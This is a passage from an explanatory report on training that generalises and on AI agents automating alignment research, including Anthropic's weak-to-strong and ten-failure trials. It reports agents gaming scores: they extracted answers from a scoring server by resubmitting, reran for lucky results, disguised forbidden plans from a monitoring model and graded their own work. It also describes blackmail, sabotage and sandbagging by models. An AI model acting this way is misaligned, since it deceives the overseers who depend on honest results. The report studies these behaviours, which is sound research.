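Both copies became much better at mathematics, but the one that imitated solutions got worse at programming and at all four tests that need little reasoning, shown in the bottom half of the table. Similarly, when Yin and colleagues trained their small model to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions, its score on advanced science questions fell from 43.4 to 10.1.

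Huan and colleagues think the reason is that reinforcement learning changes a model less. The model learns from its own attempts, so training strengthens what it already sometimes does, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing. Relative to the starting model, the reinforcement-learning copy had changed less than the imitation copy, both in its internal activity and in the probabilities it gave to words. On mathematics problems, the words whose use changed most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So".

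Huan and colleagues measure how much carries over with an index, which is a model's average relative gain on one group of tests divided by its average relative gain in mathematics. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the average gain was 52% on the four tests that need little reasoning and 176% in mathematics, so the index is 52/176, or about 29%. Most of that comes from one test, CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. Scores on the other three rose by 8% on average, so without CoQA the index would be about 5%. A fairer summary than the 29% figure is that reinforcement learning on mathematics did no harm to these abilities and improved some of them a little.

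Huan and colleagues could mark every answer in these tests as right or wrong, so their experiment shows that training on one checkable subject can help with others. That is encouraging for tasks like writing the code for an experiment, but it does not show that the training helps a model decide which experiment to run.

### Using both kinds of reward

If training on checkable tasks does not improve performance on open-ended ones enough, developers can train on both. Yin and colleagues trained on an even mix of math and chat prompts, using one reward model to score all the responses. The math score was the same as with math prompts alone, and the AlpacaEval score was 19.7 points higher. Replacing the reward model with an answer check for the math half raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5.

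The order of training also mattered. A model trained first on mathematics with the answer check and then on chat scored 83.2 on MATH500, the best of all the 4-billion-parameter runs, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. When chat training came first, the later mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 but barely changed the Arena-Hard score. Further training on checkable tasks can therefore undo some of a model's gains on open-ended ones, by at least one measure.

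Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, combined the two kinds of reward by rating individual steps. To rate a step in a mathematics solution, they had a model finish the solution several times from that point and checked how often the answer was correct. This method can't show whether an explanation is engaging, so for that they used a judge model adjusted to agree with a few human ratings. A step counted as good if the judge model approved more than half of the explanations continued from it. They then trained a single model on both kinds of rating to score new steps, and its scores helped with every quality they measured.

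Shen and colleagues found that the best use of the scores depended on whether anyone could verify the quality being scored. For mathematics, the largest gains came from having the model propose several next steps and keep the one with the highest score. For subjective qualities, where the scores are noisier, using the scores in training worked better. This makes sense, since picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to select options the rater overrated.

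*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) takes a similar approach to open-ended writing. It proposes a learned reward that recognizes expert writing, because models optimized without an automatic check tend to produce fluent but poor text.

All these methods provide a training signal for open-ended tasks, so they don't need a model to generalize from checkable ones. They are a sensible choice for explanations and writing, where experts can recognize good work. To use them for an overall safety assessment, developers would first need raters who could tell a sound assessment from an unsound one.

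### Does good conduct carry over?

An automated researcher also has to behave well in situations its developers did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far training in good conduct carries over to new situations. It placed models in fictional dilemmas where, acting on their own, they could achieve their goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time.

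They think the main cause was that nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of conversations, while in the dilemmas it used tools and acted on its own. What it learned from conversations did not carry over well enough, even though both situations called for the same values.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of it behaving well in very similar dilemmas, and the rate fell only to 15%. They then used examples in which the model also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

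Kutasov and colleagues next trained on examples less like the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This training matched the best earlier result with one twenty-eighth of the data. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before training, they had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they left this step out, the rate was 19%.

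Both kinds of training could bring the misconduct rate on the original test down to about 1%. The most important difference appeared in separate automated audits, where training on close copies of the test did not reduce misconduct and the model trained to give advice did best. A researcher, human or AI, who looked only at the original test could not have told the broad improvement from the narrow one. Kutasov and colleagues consider the narrow kind risky because it hides the problem from the test without fixing most of it.

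Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that training can carry over to situations very unlike the examples. But the later reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model harmless, and they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

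OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful experiment from March 2026. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, another on as many about AIs choosing to behave badly, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

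On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. In realistic conversations, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, the researchers found no significant difference on average. So the documents had less effect on tests that resembled them less.

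It is hard to say why Anthropic had more success. Its documents described one character in detail, while OpenAI's described many different AIs, and the two companies then trained their models differently. Nobody has yet compared both sets of documents in the same model with the same later training.

OpenAI's experiment is also relevant to Amodei's claim. During the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, scores for conduct in conversation improved on every test except the one about blackmail, although nothing in the training rewarded good conduct. A model that reasons better may be better at working out what is right, what a grader wants, or both. OpenAI recommends that future studies check whether its document training makes models more aligned or only more aware of tests. The same check would help explain the gains from reinforcement learning.

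By December 2026, Anthropic's experience was still mixed. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience, and it is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found training that carried over widely only after trying several kinds that did not. They could tell the kinds apart only because they had kept some tests separate. Lindsey's team now studies generalization partly so that developers can predict how training will shape a model.

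### Why a judge's score is not enough

The experiments differ in what they trained and tested, and also in what decided the score:

| Study | Training task | Reward or signal | Test task | What decided the score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, larger model | Mathematics | Answer check | Open-ended requests | A judge model's preference | 14.2 → 35.6 |
| Yin and colleagues, larger model | Chat | Reward model | Open-ended requests | A judge model's preference | 14.2 → 63.6 |
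| Yin and colleagues, larger model | Chat | Reward model | Mathematics | Known answers | 68.4 → 81.0 |
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics | Answer check | Programming | Known answers | 29.7 → 40.6 |
| Huan and colleagues | Mathematics | Answer check | Following precise instructions | Known answers | 69.2 → 70.0 |
| OpenAI | Mathematics, code, reasoning questions | Automatic checks | Conduct in conversation | Whether the reply showed misconduct | Better on all tests but one |
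| Kutasov and colleagues | Dilemmas like the test | Examples to imitate | Dilemmas with a chance to misbehave | Whether the model misbehaved | 22% → 15% misconduct |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Ethical advice to users | Examples to imitate | Dilemmas with a chance to misbehave | Whether the model misbehaved | 22% → about 1% misconduct |

None of the tests is a hard-to-supervise research task. The closest are the open-ended requests, which a judge model scores. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, far more than a count of correct answers would change with a change of judge. The judges still ranked the same training method best, so the comparison between methods holds, but only as a measure of how highly the judges rated the replies.

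For most chat requests this is a reasonable thing to measure, since a reply that people like is usually a good one. On a hard-to-supervise task, a rising score can hide a growing problem. Suppose a model has to choose the sounder of two experiment designs, and does so 100 times. In 70 cases the flaw in the worse design is obvious, and the judge always prefers the sounder one. In the other 30 the flaw is subtle, and the judge prefers the sounder design only 6 times. (These numbers are invented.) Compare a model that guesses with one that has learned to pick whatever the judge prefers:

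| | Guessing | After training on the judge's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the judge approves | 50 | 100 |
| Sound choices, obvious flaws | 35 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Sound choices, subtle flaws | 15 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

The model gets a perfect score from the judge, and it did improve overall, from 50 sound choices to 76. But it now does worse than chance on subtle flaws, where people most need help.

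Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports a similar problem with today's models. How good an AI's work looks to an AI reviewer can be surprisingly poorly related to how much the work achieved. This is partly because runs in which the AI cheats and overstates its results also accomplish less. Some write-ups convinced reviewers even when the reviewers were told to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred.

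Developers could instead train models on a checkable task that resembles the research task. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will also become good at designing new ones. The two tasks seem similar because both require understanding what makes models lie. But if the existing tests score a cautious tone as honesty, the model will learn to predict which models sound cautious rather than which are honest.

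A more direct experiment would keep Yin and colleagues' design but end by testing the model on research judgements whose outcome somebody knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing these from questions that only a specialist can judge and from projects that finished after the model's training data ends. Carlsmith proposes similar sources. Researchers could give the model a project's notes, code and meeting records from partway through.

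With such material, researchers could train three copies of one model: the first on a narrow set of checkable tasks, the second on a much broader set, and the third on non-specialists' ratings of research decisions. They would then give each copy the records of half-finished alignment projects and ask which conclusion the evidence supported, or what to try next. Non-specialists would rate the answers, and the researchers would separately compare the answers with the projects' eventual results.

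If the second copy did clearly better than the first when judged against the real outcomes, that would support Amodei's claim. If the third copy pleased the non-specialists but did no better against the outcomes, that would support Bowkis and colleagues' warning about approval. Amodei's claim is about a trend, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison with larger models and longer training to see whether the benefit of breadth grows.

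Even this experiment would test some judgements better than others. Researchers can check whether a finished project's conclusion has held up so far and how its chosen direction turned out, but not what the team would have found if it had followed the model's advice and tried something else.

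## Trials of AI agents on alignment problems that have a score

Unlike the training experiments, two trials at Anthropic in 2026 asked models to do alignment research. The researchers picked problems with a numerical score, so a program could grade each attempt and the agents could learn soon afterward whether an idea had worked.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported the first trial in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only labels from a less capable one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to train AI that is smarter than they are. Some of its labels are wrong, and a good training method gets the strong model to do the task well without copying those mistakes.

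The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. In the main task, a model compares two chatbot replies and picks the better one. The researchers knew the correct answer for each pair but withheld it from the agents, which had only the teacher's predictions.

Wen and colleagues scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR). This compares the student with the teacher and with a ceiling, which is the accuracy the student reaches if it trains on the correct answers:

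PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. With a PGR of 0.23, the student gains 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 points and is right 64.6% of the time. With a PGR of 0.97, it is right 79.4% of the time, almost as often as if it had trained on the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

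The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human researchers. If they worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They also tuned existing methods rather than trying to invent new ones, while the agents could start from the researchers' code. But agents' time is cheap, whereas 800 hours of human work would have cost $120,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its second trial.

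### How the agents worked

Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a store of code. An agent would think of a method, train a student with it, and send the student's answers to a server, which returned the PGR. The agents chose their own steps. In earlier runs, a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing had worked worse because it made agents start full-scale training before checking an idea's premise, whereas agents that chose their own steps ran a small experiment first.

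One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A stranger method reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples where the teacher's label best fit how the student already grouped similar examples internally. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. This supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, at least when a score has already identified which methods are worth checking.

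People did help a lot in one way, by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each example gets. Without these hints, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, like having the student learn from its own predictions, and made slower progress. They still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The crowding is an example of the sameness that worries Bowkis's team and Pfau. Here it was easy to see and fix, because the researchers could count the kinds of method the agents were trying. That count would not have revealed a blind spot that all nine agents shared.

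Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. It did in this trial because the server made it easy to identify the successful experiments, but a team choosing between research directions has no such filter.

### How far the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues next tested two of the agents' methods on judging whether solutions to math and programming problems are correct. The agents had not used these tasks for development. The researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before any training, which were much less accurate on code.

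The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and data on which replies people find helpful. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the full report, this method had reached 0.78 in the main trial, so it was not the one behind the headline figure. It corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's own predictions from before training. On the production data, those predictions were too weak to correct much. The researchers had obtained them by making the model choose between A and B in a single word, and they suspect that another approach, such as letting it reason first, would have worked better. This single failure is weak evidence that the agents' ideas cannot work at scale, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

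Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. A human researcher who spent 800 hours trying to raise one score might do the same.

### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with weak supervision:

- On math, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually the right one, so they could ignore the teacher.
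- On code, they wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which ones worked. They also sorted the solutions by which model seemed to have written them, and worked out which groups tended to be right.
- They trained the same method many times with different random numbers, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next student.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring server.

In the last trick, an agent submits its answers, changes one of them and submits again. If the PGR goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. On a test with 1,000 questions and, again, a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, the change moves accuracy by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.1/20 = 0.005. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

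Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but none of them foresaw these tricks. When they patched the system, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected the hacks and disqualified the entries. They had developed the methods on the chat task because it was the hardest to hack.

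Taking the most common answer is a good way to solve a math problem. It counts as a hack here only because the researchers wanted to learn about weak teachers, a purpose the PGR formula does not capture. Testing on a separate set of questions does not necessarily expose such a trick. On math and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions that were harder or came from other sources, because those questions had the same patterns.

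Unlimited submissions also make the 0.97 figure less certain. The agents never saw the answers to the chat test, but they saw their score on it after every attempt, so Wen and colleagues accept that the test was part of development. The 0.94 on math is better evidence that the best method is sound.

### Ten alignment failures

The second trial, which Chen and colleagues reported in August 2026, dealt with ten failures that models show today. For each one, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, then chose a method. It had to describe the method in a short paper before seeing how the method performed, so it couldn't make up a justification afterwards. A monitoring model then read the code and blocked anything that trained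 on benchmark questions or copied a stronger model's answers. If the method passed, the agent had about half an hour on one chip to train a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

The score works like PGR, with a perfect result as the ceiling. If training raises a model's benchmark score from 0.40 to 0.70, the method has closed (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5 of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the final score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of three gaps has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4. If a method leaves any benchmark unimproved, its final score is zero. An agent therefore gains little by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

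| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy when the user wants something else | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when someone presses it | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
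| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Caves to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

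For each failure, the researchers picked a model with plenty of room to improve. The number of methods the agents tried ranged from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy, where they had the least success.

### Did the models really get better?

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that damaged general ability, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. They tested each trained model on general knowledge, arithmetic word problems and following precise instructions. A method failed if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so the intervals are wide and a model could lose around 11 points without failing. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer would probably not accept a loss of that size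 in a product. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

The evidence on safety is stronger. For every failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on all ten of these. Some hidden benchmarks were new parts of ones the agents had used, such as unfamiliar games for power seeking. Others were quite different. For prompt injection, the agents worked on attacks in ordinary text, while the hidden benchmark tested the model as an agent using tools.

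Because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading methods to study further, they tested the chosen methods again with Petri, an automated auditing tool whose situations did not come from any of the benchmarks. The chosen methods beat the original models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

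When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. So the good results depended on people having already built several different benchmarks for the same failure. A newly discovered failure may not have any benchmarks yet.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the research team implemented these ideas. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

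The human researchers were at a large disadvantage because they could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The geometric mean made this disadvantage larger, since an idea that helps on three benchmarks but leaves a fourth unchanged scores zero. An agent that sees the zero can fix the problem in the next round. Every human idea scored zero on reward hacking and on social bias. On power seeking, the only human idea closed 23% of the gap but failed the capability check.

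The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose 150 methods all have a true score of 50%, and chance shifts each measurement by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The highest measurement will typically be about 63%, which is 13 points too high. The best of seven equally good human ideas would typically be only about 7 points too high. The scores in this example are invented, and luck of this size can't explain results like those on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%.

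However, it could explain a good part of the difference on deception. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of that gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' best method in each run with the average human idea. Anthropic puts the agents' best method 20% ahead of the best human idea, which implies that the human idea closed about 68% of the gap.

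Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labor rather than as a direct contest. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine those methods. A fairer contest would let people see their scores and try again for several days, then compare each side's best methods on a benchmark that neither had used. Agents cost about $4 an hour, so they would probably still be the better value.

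Human ideas did not help the agents either. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The results were about the same. Hints had helped a lot in the first trial, but the agents may not have needed them here because they had already read about good methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking 95% used another. Chen and colleagues warn that their comparison does not show human ideas to be useless, since both groups of agents had read a survey full of them.

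When agents had to propose methods that a judge model considered novel, the benchmark scores were as good or better. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In practice, a developer would want today's model to help align the next one. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic does before a release. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent training methods, and it had to reduce all ten failures together without making any of them significantly worse.

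In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same Petri score used to measure this result, so the audits were no longer an independent test. The released model's training also had to deal with many things that these ten scores leave out. Nobody has yet checked whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

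### A narrower title

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* was retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* in a later version. The main results are the same, but the wording is more careful in several places. The first version's summary described the methods as "preserving general capability", while the later one says they "largely" preserve it, which better fits the losses in instruction following. The later summary also calls the human researchers' methods "one-shot", which makes clear from the start that those researchers could not iterate.

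The most important change is to the paper's reason for thinking this research is safe to automate. The original version said that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The new wording is more accurate because people chose those benchmarks, and judge models grade some of them. Fallible judgement still enters the process, but before the agents start work.

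### Cheating by research agents

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 search the agents' records for cheating. It found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had retrained the same model hoping to get a higher score by luck. In ten, an agent had made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. A few cases involved more than one of these. Only one attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

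The rate might be much higher in research with less structure. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models 38 research tasks without suggesting that they cheat. The models hacked the evaluation 2.9% of the time on the 18 tasks that required a specific working program, and 30.5% of the time on the 20 open-ended tasks, where an agent might also design the experiment, evaluate the result and write the report. Every model cheated on at least three tasks. One task was to certify a model, and every agent that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself.

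Huang and colleagues' prompts did not forbid cheating and told agents to reach a pass mark, so a stricter prompt might lower both rates. The comparison between the two kinds of task is more informative, and it is bad news for automating research that cannot be precisely specified, because an agent has more opportunities to cheat when it controls the evidence as well as the result. In many cases the agents did not seem to plan on cheating from the start. Where the researchers could identify when cheating began, it was typically about 70% of the way through, often after an agent had come across something like exposed test answers.

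Chen's team avoided much of this problem by having a separate program do the scoring. That isn't possible when the agent's task is to produce the evaluation itself. Other agents could check the work, but *Aligning Autoresearch* finds that current agents are not yet good enough at locating hacks. The paper measures this skill with HackBench, a test it introduces.

### Agents that could not see their score

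Agents in both Anthropic trials got a score after every attempt. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without giving them any feedback on their answers. The task came from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Given a concept, such as text in Portuguese, an agent had to find which of 131,072 features best represented it. It could write its own test sentences and see which features responded before submitting a single answer.

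Tan and colleagues scored the feature on how strongly it responds to the concept compared with other features, how well it separates the concept from similar things (such as English text about Portuguese), and whether strengthening it makes the model produce the concept. The overall score is the average of the three. The best of ten agents, running on the model Kimi K3, scored 74.3, 92.9 and 30.3, for an overall score of 65.8. Features that human experts had selected scored 85.6 overall.

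The agents were nearly as good as the experts at separating the concept from similar things (92.9 against 98.9). They were much worse on the effect of strengthening a feature, where no agent scored above 31.5 and the experts scored 57.8. This second comparison may be unfair, because the agents' tool reported only how features responded, while some of the expert features came from public collections made for steering models. But the agents also designed sensible comparisons and then often misread their own measurements, which better tools would not have prevented.

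If this is common, it matters a lot for open-ended research. An agent that misreads an experiment but sees a score will notice that its next attempt has failed and try something else. Without a score, the agent will include the misreading in its report. No group of agents in the trial received this feedback, so the trial cannot show how much its absence hurt. Running the same 20 tasks with and without a score after each attempt would be a cheap way to measure the effect.

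### What a score leaves out

Wen's team needed the correct answers to calculate PGR. People supervising an AI smarter than themselves will not have these answers, and if they did, they could train the AI on them directly. The trial therefore leaves out what is probably the hardest part of the real problem, finding out whether a method has worked when nobody can grade the result. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about hard-to-supervise tasks of this kind.

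The substitute may also be too easy because the larger model has little reason to share the small Qwen model's mistakes. The small model makes them because it knows too little, and the larger one trained on far better data. A future model that learned from human writing may well share people's mistakes. For example, if nearly all alignment researchers misunderstood what an honesty test measures, the model could learn the same misunderstanding from their papers.

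Anthropic chose the problem partly because it hoped the results would help with fuzzy tasks. If agents find a method that works in many fields, developers could use it to train models on work that people judge poorly, such as planning a research project. The idea is reasonable, but in the trial, a method that did well on math made results worse on code. The researchers could tell only because the code tasks had known answers. Research plans don't, so the researchers might not notice a similar failure there.

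Anthropic describes the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" and does not claim to have built a general-purpose alignment scientist. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without gaming them. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) had made a similar argument a month earlier. It argued that AI is rapidly taking over the technical work, and that the scarce skill is turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging whether the question still captures the worry. Africa did not expect AI to replace that judgement within 18 months.

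Some later evidence supports this. In October 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people still played a pivotal role when creating benchmarks with agents, especially in coming up with the ideas. In the trial on ten failures, people chose the failures and validated the benchmarks. They read about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each candidate benchmark before accepting it.

Both Anthropic trials therefore cover only one of the four recurring tasks, tuning a method against a benchmark, which they show agents can already do well. The agents also made some choices about direction, but only within a problem that people had set, and they could soon see from a score whether they had chosen well. They did not design an honesty test, combine evidence to judge whether a model is safe, or decide which failures deserve attention. The interpretability trial comes closer to gathering evidence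 about a model's safety, though its agents looked for concepts like Portuguese rather than signs of scheming.

Chen and colleagues suggest ways to automate more of this. One is a system that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and builds a realistic test for it. Another is a model that predicts which new failures the next generation of models will have. Developers could train it to predict the known failures of one generation from what they knew about the previous one. This would partly check the choice of what to work on, but only against failures that somebody eventually noticed. Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as failures become harder to observe. An agent can test hundreds of ideas when each test takes half an hour, but not when a failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for days.

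Another proposal is to collect far more scored problems, which Carlsmith calls number-go-up tasks, into one large benchmark of safety research (frmsaul, 2026, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*). Nobody has built it yet. Smaller benchmarks exist for particular skills, including Tan's and one for auditing models, and AI companies already measure some of these abilities internally. Researchers could use a shared benchmark to learn which tasks they can hand to which model. It might also reveal a model that deliberately does poor safety research, as OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing. frmsaul mainly hopes that companies would compete for the top score, as they do on capabilities benchmarks.

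Such competition would probably make agents better at scored safety problems quite quickly. It would also encourage companies to train on problems that resemble the benchmark, which would make the score a weaker guide to how well agents do other research. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

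## Records of open-ended work and of conduct in use

Outside such trials, agents usually work without a score. By late 2026, people had graded enough of this work to give some idea of whether models were becoming as good at it as they were at tasks where a program can check the answer. Models had improved greatly on those checkable tasks over the previous year.

### A proof that nobody had to read

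In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the spacing of prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*.

Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need about 200 days for the first version and 21 hours for the second. But people can know the proof is right without reading either version, as long as they confirm that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and that the definitions are the usual ones. The program checks the rest, so it doesn't matter whether reviewers share Claude's blind spots or like its style.

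The checker also made it safe to shorten the proof, because it would reject the result if Claude removed a necessary step. Anyone who shortened an overall safety assessment would have to judge which evidence mattered, and no program would catch the mistake if they cut the wrong part.

### Paid freelance projects

The best sign of progress on work that no program can check is the rise in scores on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025). The index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model.

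More than half of that rise came with a single release. Anthropic's previous model in the series, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Anthropic's results for the two Fable models allow a comparison with other kinds of work:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 |
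| Scientific research with tools (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 22.0 |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 16.7 |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 13.6 |
| Hard exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.6% | 74.2% | 8.6 |
| Office work, graded by rubric (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 4.6 |

The freelance projects show a larger gain than either coding test, which would be surprising if open-ended work were falling further behind. But the office work in the last row is also open-ended, and it improved least. These are also Anthropic's figures for its own product. No other model in the comparison comes near 41.3%, so it is too early to say whether the jump is part of a general trend or due to something particular about how Anthropic trained this model.

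Freelance projects are an easier kind of fuzzy task because an evaluator can check the agent's work against a client's brief and a professional's finished work. If an agent succeeds on 41 projects in 100 and the client can tell which 41, the client can use those and hire people for the rest. A developer with 41 sound safety assessments out of 100 would be in a much worse position if nobody could tell which were sound. The index is therefore good evidence that models are improving at work people can judge, but it doesn't cover the tasks where Bowkis and colleagues expect people's judgement to fail.

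Even on office work, how models rank depends on the scoring method. AA-Briefcase reports both a rubric score and an Elo rating, which comes from comparing outputs head to head. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 61.8% to 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 leads on Elo, 1,800 to 1,611. On the usual Elo scale, a 189-point lead means that Opus 5.5's work is preferred in about 75% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−189/400)) ≈ 0.75. Either the rubric leaves out much of what makes the work good, or the comparisons reward something that doesn't matter, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

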